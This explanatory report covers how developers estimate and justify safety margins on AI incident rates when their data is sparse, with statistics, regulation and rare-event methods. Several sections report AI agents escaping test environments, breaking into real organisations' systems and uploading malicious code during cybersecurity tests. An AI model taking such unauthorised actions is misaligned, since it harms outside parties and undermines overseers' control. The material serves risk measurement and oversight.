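# Justifying safety margins in AI incident-rate estimates when a developer's own incident data is sparse

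## What an incident-rate estimate is and why it needs a margin

An incident-rate estimate is a figure for how often an AI system causes harm, or does something its developer has forbidden, relative to how much people use it. Developers need these estimates to decide whether to release a model, how much freedom to give it and what to tell a regulator. A developer with a long record of incidents can calculate the rate from its own logs. A developer with few or no recorded incidents has to take a rate from another source, adjust it to its own case and add a safety margin to allow for error. It also has to justify the size of that margin.

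Suppose a developer has built an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as writing and running code. The agent has completed 20,000 runs with no recorded incidents. Before offering it to more customers, the developer must say whether incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the limit it has declared acceptable. The observed rate of zero is under that limit, but it is weak evidence that the true rate is too. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, and every run had the same independent chance of an incident, the developer would expect two incidents in 20,000 runs but would still see none about 14% of the time. The developer therefore needs an estimate above zero and a justification for how far above zero it is.

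### The terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a prohibited action with real effects, such as deleting a customer's files or entering a computer it had no permission to enter. The developer has to fix this definition before it starts counting, because otherwise it could change the definition to exclude an awkward event. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but didn't, either because someone stopped it or because it happened to do no harm. Exposure is the number of opportunities for an incident, measured in a unit that suits the system, such as runs or conversations for a language model or miles for a self-driving car. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure.

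A developer has to choose what to count in both the numerator and the denominator of that fraction. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, 2026). The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. Counting incidents gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000 runs, while counting affected runs gives about 1 in 23,500, which is twice as high. Either count is defensible, but a developer has to count in the same unit it uses to state its limit.

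A developer's own record consists of its incidents and its exposure. A borrowed rate, which statisticians also call an external base rate, is an incident rate taken from another developer, model, period or industry. The developer combines the two into a best estimate, which is the central estimate of the rate with no caution added. The safety margin is a deliberate gap, either between the best estimate and the figure the developer uses for its decision, or between that figure and the acceptable limit. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 1 incident in 50,000 runs, it plans on 1 in 20,000, and the acceptable limit is 1 in 10,000. The gap between the first two figures is a margin, and so is the gap between the last two.

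It helps to keep caution out of the best estimate. If a developer raises each input slightly "to be safe" and then adds a margin, nobody, including the developer, can tell how much caution the final figure contains. A later reviewer cannot tell whether that figure is too high or still too low.

### Why the records are sparse

Serious incidents are rare. At Anthropic's rate of 1 incident in 47,000 runs, about two in three developers with 20,000 runs each would have none to report. Anthropic's runs were security tests, so the rate for ordinary customer use could be quite different. A developer with no recorded incidents may therefore be no safer than its competitors and may just have run its system too few times to see one.

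The developer also doesn't run the same system for long. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, allows for quick turnover. Under its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer sends the regulator an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It may skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. Further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use can each require the developer to revisit its safety case, even if the model keeps its name. Each such change raises the question of how far earlier runs still count as evidence.

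Logging is a further weakness. According to a recital in the code, information about the run-up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer learns of the event. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the European Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

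Early deployment is also small, often on purpose. The code recommends staged access as one of its safety measures, in which a developer admits only vetted users at first and adds more as monitoring results come in. This is sensible, but the more carefully a developer rolls out its system, the less exposure it has when it must decide on the next stage.

### None happened, none found, or no chance for one

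A record may show zero incidents because none occurred, because nobody noticed the ones that did, or because the runs gave the system hardly any opportunity to cause one. The count is the same in all three cases.

Anthropic's search shows how an incident can escape notice. The company used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. It found those runs in August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and discovered a fourth incident among them, dating from January. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company had the means to search its own records on a large scale.

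It is hard to judge which runs gave an agent the opportunity to cause an incident. Anthropic searched only transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That was sensible, because a run in a sealed environment doesn't test whether an agent will break into outside systems. But the company had told the model in those tests that it had no internet access, and it later turned out that the company had misjudged which runs were connected. The choice of exposure can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* has a far larger total in its headline. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of 1 in 120 million, some 2,500 times lower than 1 in 47,000. The larger denominator is useful only if an incident of this kind could have occurred in those transcripts. The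 Next Web reported that all four incidents took place in tests built by a single outside partner, which suggests that the relevant exposure was narrower still.

Suppose again that the invented developer's true rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000. If it detects every incident, it has a 14% chance of a clean record over its 20,000 runs. If it detects only half of them, the chance rises to 37%. If it detects all of them but only 2,000 of the runs gave the agent access to anything it could damage, the chance is 82%, and a clean record is almost worthless as evidence. A developer that reports zero incidents should therefore also report how it looked for them and in how many runs one could have happened.

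### What the EU code requires

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, and large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. An agent that deletes one customer's files would probably fall outside it. But any developer with little incident data has to take the steps the chapter sets out, and three of its measures apply directly to the incident-rate estimate.

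Under Measure 3.1, developers that have signed the code gather model-independent information, meaning evidence that is not tied to one particular model. One of the measure's eight example methods is reviewing historical incident data and incident databases. Others include literature reviews, expert interviews and forecasts of general trends. Borrowing a rate is thus accepted but not compulsory. When signatories later estimate the risk, they must take into account at least the information they have gathered, so a developer that looks up its competitors' incidents cannot leave them out because it dislikes the result.

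Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, in numbers, words or a mixture. The estimate can be "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" combined with "high impact", or a percentage range set against a range of damage in euros. Signatories don't have to produce an incident rate, but doing so makes the safety margin easier to check. Anyone can check whether 1 in 20,000 is below 1 in 10,000, but an outsider can't measure the margin a developer says it has allowed if the developer only calls its risk "moderate".

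Under Measure 4.1, signatories set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and apply them with a safety margin, which must allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties of three kinds. The first is change in the sources of risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the developer has assessed it. The second is error in the assessment, such as tests that did not reveal everything the model can do, or a poor track record for similar assessments. The third is failure of the safeguards, which people or the model itself may circumvent, switch off or subvert. For the invented developer, these might be an upgrade planned for next month, incidents missing from its logs, and an approval step that customers learn to click through.

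Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but sets no number, formula or minimum. The glossary defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for the purpose. But under Measure 7.2, the developer must give the regulator a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including details of the margin, and must name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

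Leaving the number out is defensible because the risks have little in common, the methods for estimating them are young, and a fixed multiplier that suited cyberattacks could be absurd for biological weapons. But it lets developers choose their own margin. As CSET pointed out, they also decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, and assessments up to 2025 had found such thresholds "almost universally undefined" across the industry. A developer can pair a generous margin with a lax limit and end up no more cautious than before, so a margin is meaningful only if the developer also states its limit. The developer needs to state its method too. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how developers' biological-risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and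 reporting formats differ.

### The code's legal standing

The code is a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which is mandatory. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, noted that Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026.

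Signing the code gives developers a lighter burden of proof, but not immunity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. CSET wrote of a "presumption of conformity" for signatories, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A developer that follows Measure 4.1 to the letter may still break the law if its margin is badly reasoned.

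Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, has had the power to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and in the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a press report in which a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. To calculate an incident rate, the office would need to know the exposure as well as the number of incidents.

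In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment. The Commission officially confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

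A developer that has to defend a margin under these conditions does best to work in a fixed order. First, it counts its own incidents and exposure and works out how much it can conclude from them. It then chooses whose record to borrow a rate from and adjusts that rate for differences between the two cases. The code's lighter rules for "similarly safe or safer" models may also help at this step. Next, it combines the adjusted rate with its own data to get a best estimate. Only after that, it sets the margin and has someone independent check the whole calculation.

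## What the developer's own record can show

The hypothetical developer's 20,000 incident-free runs can rule out high incident rates, but they can't show that the rate is zero. A short calculation gives the upper limit on the rate.

### The rule of three

The calculation uses the Poisson model, the standard description of rare events that happen independently and at a constant rate. If the true incident rate is λ per run, a developer that makes n runs should expect λn incidents on average. The actual number varies by chance, and the probability of exactly k incidents is

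P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

When k = 0, this simplifies to e^(−λn). At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, λn is 2 for the invented developer, so the chance of a clean record is e^(−2), the 14% mentioned earlier.

The 95% upper bound is the incident rate λ at which the developer would have only a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in n runs. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. For 20,000 runs, that is 1.5 in 10,000, which is above the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000.

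Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 1.5 in 10,000. That claim would need a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about which rates were plausible before seeing the data.

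The developer should also choose the confidence level before it looks at the result. Its clean record supports the limit of 1 in 10,000 at 86% confidence, so the developer could meet the limit by deciding afterwards that 85% was enough. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the multiplier from 3.00 to 4.61 and the bound to 2.3 in 10,000.

If the developer has seen incidents, it finds the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. The multiplier is then larger, so the developer needs more exposure.

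| Incidents seen | Multiplier | 95% upper bound after 20,000 runs | Runs needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Runs needed to support 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.00 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2.37 in 10,000 | 47,400 | 4.74 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.15 in 10,000 | 63,000 | 6.30 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 3.88 in 10,000 | 77,500 | 7.75 million |

The hypothetical developer therefore needs 10,000 more runs without an incident to show that it meets its limit. If the limit were 1 in a million, it would need nearly three million more.

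A safe agent can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without an incident. For a 90% chance, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000, roughly 28 times lower than the limit. A developer that plans its testing around a clean record should expect to need much more exposure than the first row of the table suggests.

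The developer should also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose it aims for 30,000 clean runs, but continues to 47,400 if there is one incident and to 63,000 if there are two. If its true rate is exactly at the limit, it has a 5% chance of passing at the first checkpoint but about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three, so it would be wrong to label the final figure "95%".

A subtler mistake is to treat the bound as an estimate and use it in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. Suppose the developer tracks ten kinds of incident and has seen none of them in its 20,000 runs. Adding up a bound of 1.5 in 10,000 for each kind gives 15 in 10,000, but the bound for the total is still 1.5 in 10,000 because the same runs were free of all ten. *The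 Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in later predictions and decisions, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative". The developer's 1.5 in 10,000 is therefore an upper limit on the incident rate its record allows, and it still has no best estimate of that rate.

### The same problem in self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem a decade ago. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour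 would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the paper was published, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

That was the most favourable case, since it assumed no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%. The precision of such an estimate depends only on the number of events, and 20% precision takes 96 of them. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. An AI developer would likewise need about 96 incidents to know its incident rate to within 20%, and it would surely have withdrawn the system long before then.

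Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, almost the 275 million required if there were no deaths. But Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Whoever was at fault, a count of deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars has to include this one. One death raises the multiplier to 4.74 and the requirement to about 435 million miles. According to Clubic, Waymo still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

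Waymo does have enough data to report on injuries, and it puts its injury crashes involving pedestrians 93% below the human benchmark. Less serious events are more common, so evidence about them builds up faster. An AI developer can therefore count near misses as well as incidents. But a drop in near misses doesn't prove that incidents have dropped too. Zhao and colleagues make this point about disengagements, which are when a human driver takes over from the car. Better software can make drivers less alert and less ready to step in, and a company judged on its disengagements has an incentive to reduce them without reducing the danger.

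### What breaks the bound

The 3/n formula is correct only if runs are independent and equally likely to produce an incident, future use resembles past use, and the developer notices every incident. When one of these conditions fails, the true bound is usually higher, sometimes by a large factor.

Incidents often share a cause. Suppose the 20,000 runs came from 400 customers with 50 runs each, and whether the agent does damage depends entirely on how the customer has set it up. Repeat runs under the same set-up add no information. The developer has in effect tested 400 set-ups, and the bound is 3/400, or 75 in 10,000, fifty times higher than before. Real cases lie between full independence and this complete dependence on set-up. The developer should at least report how many separate customers, tasks and configurations its runs cover, because 20,000 runs of the same nightly job are weak evidence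 about anything else.

The model also changes. If the developer replaced it after 15,000 runs, only 5,000 runs are direct evidence about the current version, and they support a weaker bound of 6 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues point out that a failure can lead to a redesign that may make the earlier data obsolete. They allow one argument for keeping old data, which is that the overall rate may have stayed roughly constant if a separate, simpler safety system prevents most accidents and has not changed. For an AI agent, this system might be a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The argument is weaker if the new model attempts things the sandbox wasn't built to stop.

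Test runs may differ from real use in ways that look trivial. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests and had another model reword each one 25 times, without trying to trick the system. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer was roughly 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A developer whose test prompts all come from the same few employees has probably sampled a narrow range of wordings.

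A change in the mix of uses matters even when each use stays the same. Suppose 18,000 of the runs were internal coding tasks and 2,000 were on customers' systems, but after launch 90% of runs will be on customers' systems. The clean record can't rule out that all the risk lies in the customer runs. The bound for those runs alone is 3/2,000, and since they will make up 90% of use, the bound for the whole is 13.5 in 10,000, nine times the figure the developer would get by pooling its runs.

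Finally, the developer may miss incidents. If it notices each one with probability d, the incidents in its log arrive at a rate of dλ, so the bound becomes 3/(dn). If d is 80%, the 20,000 runs count as only 16,000, and the bound rises from 1.5 to 1.9 in 10,000. If d is 50%, the bound is 3 in 10,000. Kalra and Paddock found the same weakness in the human record they used as a benchmark. Drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, but an allowance for under-reporting raised the figure to 103.

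A developer can measure its detection probability by staging incidents and counting how many its monitors catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, but a trial this small is also compatible with a detection probability of 68%, which would put the bound at 2.2 in 10,000. The staged incidents have to resemble the real ones. If the monitors cannot detect one kind of incident, even a large number of clean runs puts no upper bound on its rate.

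These corrections multiply. With 5,000 runs on the current version and 80% detection, the developer has the equivalent of 4,000 fully observed runs. That gives a bound of 7.5 in 10,000, five times the original bound.

### Getting more from the model itself

The developer can learn more from its own model before it turns to anyone else's record. An ordinary run shows only whether an incident happened. Language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on another try. The developer can measure the probability of a harmful answer, which tells it far more than one clean result.

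Angell and colleagues found that testing a model once per request can miss harmful answers that appear over many tries. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to get round the safety training. When they took only the model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 tries per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

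One way to use such probabilities is to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each of several hundred test queries was to draw out a particular harmful answer, then took the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that the upper end of such a distribution often follows a regular pattern. On a suitable scale, the ten points lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extended to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. If the risk grows by a certain amount between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of queries, the line shows how much further it should grow by the top 0.001%, which a deployment with 100,000 queries would reach.

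This forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings tested, about a third of these worst-query forecasts were too low. For an incident rate, though, the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment is more relevant. Forecasts of that chance from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Most of these tests also measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, because counting every possible harmful answer would have taken far more computation.

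The other approach is to make the failure more common, measure it, and correct for the change. Its classic form is importance sampling. The researcher builds an altered version of the model that fails often, samples its answers, and weights each failure by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the real model and 1 in 10 in the altered model. In 1,000 answers from the altered model, it appears about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so together they count as about 0.01 failures. Dividing by the 1,000 answers gives the real model's rate of about 1 in 100,000. Sampling 1,000 answers directly from the real model would usually have found no failures.

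Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a "harmful" direction to the model's internal activity, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the model's weights instead and estimated the rates of events as rare as one in a billion. In their most easily checked tests, on events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was over 800 times more efficient than direct sampling, even counting the compute used for retraining. The estimates were not very precise. On the smaller of the two models, 95% of repeated estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. Both models were also far smaller than those leading developers sell.

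Importance sampling typically goes wrong when the real model can fail in several ways but the altered model shows only one of them. The estimate then misses the others and comes out too low, or even at zero, with no sign of error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that a method that tended to overestimate performed best when underestimates were penalised heavily, while a less biased one often performed best when both kinds of error counted equally. A developer that wants to keep caution out of its best estimate should choose the less biased method and add the caution later, where a reviewer can see it.

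### One experiment in detail

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment on Qwen3-8B, an open model that the researchers had trained further to write more secure code. In the main example, the model has to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens. The secure version always takes the same time, while the insecure version is a plain equality test whose running time can leak information about the secret. Neither the original model nor the retrained one typically fails even once in 2,000 tries, so direct sampling at that scale can't show whether the training helped.

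Training had shifted the probability of each possible next word. The researchers reversed that shift, going back to the original model and then well beyond it, until insecure answers became common. They chose how far to go using a scan that didn't require anyone to judge the answers. At the chosen setting, 124 of 1,024 answers were insecure. The researchers used the word probabilities in those 124 answers to calculate the slope of the failure rate on a logarithmic scale, then extended that slope back to estimate the failure rates of the two real models. The method assumes that the line stays straight over the whole distance.

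They repeated this for 41 failure rates, 29 from short expressions like the one above and 12 from longer functions, and compared each estimate with a direct count from much larger samples. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The errors were larger for the longer functions. One estimate was five times too high and another was eight times too low. In the second case, the counted rate was 8 in 100,000 and the estimate was about 1 in 100,000. A developer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have thought its failure rate was about a tenth of the limit, when the counted rate was 80% of it.

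Importance sampling did worse on some of the same functions. In one case its estimate was barely a hundredth of the true rate, because the altered model's answers included none of the programs that made up the real failures. On the short expressions, where a failure takes only one form, it was at least as accurate as the extrapolation. A developer can run both methods on the same batch and treat a wide gap between their estimates as a warning, though agreement doesn't prove either one right.

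The results are encouraging, but they come from one fairly small model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The researchers could check the method only on failures common enough to count directly, with at least five in each comparison sample. It is unknown how well the method works on rarer failures, which are the ones a developer would most want it for.

### What these methods miss

All of these methods require someone to specify the failure first, whether as a keyword, a rule in a program or an instruction to another model acting as judge, so they can't estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has thought of. Suppose the invented developer names five ways its agent could cause harm and finds that together they occur in 1 in 100,000 runs. For every other kind of incident, it still has only the bound of 1.5 in 10,000 from its clean record. The clean record is cruder evidence, but it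 also covers unforeseen failures, provided that someone would have noticed them.

Importance sampling is also much harder to apply to an agent that works for hours and responds to websites, files and people than to a line of code. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. The weight of an answer is the product of the weights of all its words, so small differences between the real and the altered model build up over a long run and can make the estimate unstable, as Yang and colleagues explain.

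Conditions of use are harder still to reproduce. Jones and colleagues assumed that queries after launch would come from the same source as the test queries, but acknowledged that attackers adapt and users find new applications. The rate of an incident depends on how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the model fails in it, and these methods measure only how often the model fails. Studying the model alone would not have shown how often test environments are wrongly connected to the internet, as Anthropic's were.

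The invented developer might not know how often customers give the agent more access than it needs. Suppose the agent deletes something important in 1 in 1,000 runs when it has too much access, and never otherwise. If 1% of runs have too much access, the incident rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. If 20% do, it is 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. Before launch, the developer has little evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, but companies that have already released similar agents may have some.

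## Choosing whose record to borrow

The invented developer's 20,000 clean runs are compatible with any incident rate from zero to 1.5 in 10,000. To find a best estimate within that range, the developer has to borrow from a record that contains incidents. It could turn to its own earlier models, other developers, public incident databases, the people or software its agent replaces, other industries or a panel of experts. Rates from these sources can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so the choice of source often matters more than any later calculation.

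Five tests help with the choice. The record should count the same kind of event as the developer's own definition and include an exposure figure. Its incidents should have causes that could also operate in the developer's system, and should have happened under similar safeguards. Finally, the developer should choose the record before seeing the resulting rate. A record that fails a test may still be usable. The developer can often correct for different safeguards and can sometimes recount events under its own definition, but it can't calculate a rate without an exposure figure.

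### What each source gets right and wrong

The developer's own earlier models usually provide the most comparable record, because the developer already has their logs and exposure data, and many of the customers are the same. But a new model can behave very differently from the last one. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository during a test, Anthropic recreated a similar situation in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed another incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

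A single incident is also weak evidence of a trend from one model to the next. In July 2026, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models in its first incidents had stopped once it recognised a real target. When the company later re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time.

Other developers run similar systems that can fail for similar reasons, but they decide what to disclose. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during tests in May 2026, and the public learned of it only in September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google thought the events didn't warrant disclosure because they hadn't harmed the companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as one of the only AI labs that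 hadn't disclosed a security lapse until then. An estimate made over the summer that counted zero incidents for Google would have missed these break-ins.

The human or conventional system that the agent replaces may have a long record with good exposure data, as human drivers do. But people and AI agents fail for different reasons, so human crash statistics are poor evidence of the crash rate a robotaxi company will achieve. A developer should therefore use the human record mainly to set its acceptable limit, which for a robotaxi company is the human crash rate it has to beat.

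Other industries also have long records, but the similarity is even weaker. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects rates of serious product defects from car recalls, drug withdrawals, recalled meat and the US standard for acceptable cancer risk. These rates range from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%, so a developer could find support for almost any figure in between.

Unlike any past record, experts can answer the developer's exact question about its own agent with its own safeguards. However, their answers depend heavily on who is on the panel. They have probably also read the same incident reports as the developer, so their agreement with those reports is not independent confirmation.

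### The missing denominator

Public databases contain more incidents than any other source. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both draw mainly on news reports, and neither has exposure figures. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents and how widely they use AI, as well as on how often each use causes harm, which is the incident rate.

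*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of data on how much AI is used the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, an incident database can't show whether AI systems are failing twice as often, people are using them twice as much, or journalists and monitors have got better at finding failures. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because US companies must report crashes and regulators can find out how many miles the cars have driven. In hiring, by contrast, almost every Fortune 500 company uses software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many decisions AI has influenced.

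Even someone who could measure exposure would have to decide what to count. Santoro describes three candidates in healthcare: every output of an AI system, every clinical decision it informs, and every patient encounter in which it is active. Suppose a hospital links AI to harm in 10 patients over a year with 10,000 such encounters, 40,000 AI-assisted decisions and 2 million outputs. The rate is 1 in 1,000 encounters, 1 in 4,000 decisions or 1 in 200,000 outputs. A developer that borrows the per-output rate and applies it to encounters will underestimate its rate 200-fold.

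The databases also define events differently from a developer. One entry in the monitor, the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), concerns three flaws that security researchers found in Gemini and Google then patched. An AI system wrote the summary from news coverage. If no attacker used the flaws, the invented developer would call this a near miss at most. The databases also miss most of what the developer would call an incident. Mengesha and colleagues note that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English, and a customer restoring some deleted files from a backup won't be in the news.

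An entry can also stand for one victim or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 entries for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the 2025 cases came from six entries, which were reports of safety tests and broad accounts such as a statement by OpenAI about its users. The other six entries were individual cases. From 2024 to 2025, the number of entries rose sixfold and the number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold.

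New reporting laws won't soon fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that no authority has to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the gravest events, and doesn't require public disclosure either. For now, a developer can use the databases to learn what kinds of incidents happen and the minimum number that have occurred, but it can't calculate a rate from them alone.

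### Counts from the 2026 cyber tests

In the summer of 2026, several organisations searched their logs for the same kind of event, an AI agent acting on real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Among those that also published their exposure, the rates still range from about 1 in 5 to 1 in 69 million.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the three incidents from the company's first search involved six runs because four runs attacked the same organisation. The fourth incident, a single run, was not among the 141,006 runs in that search, so dividing four by 141,006 would be wrong. The later search of 481 million transcripts included training runs, tests unrelated to security and logs of subagents, which are helper agents that work on part of a task. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web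 addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did far fewer runs, under much riskier conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

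Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents and works for several leading developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the frequency of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, without giving a count.

| Record | Runs with an event | Exposure | Rate | Expected in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 | 4,186 |
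| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 runs | 1 in 35 | 571 |
| AISI, five other models | 0 | 44 runs | 95% upper bound of 1 in 15 | below 1,320 |
| Irregular, several developers | no count | no count | below 1 in 10,000 | below 2 |
| Anthropic, first search | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 | 0.85 |
| Anthropic, transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 | 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.015 |
| Anthropic, whole wide search | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million | 0.0003 |

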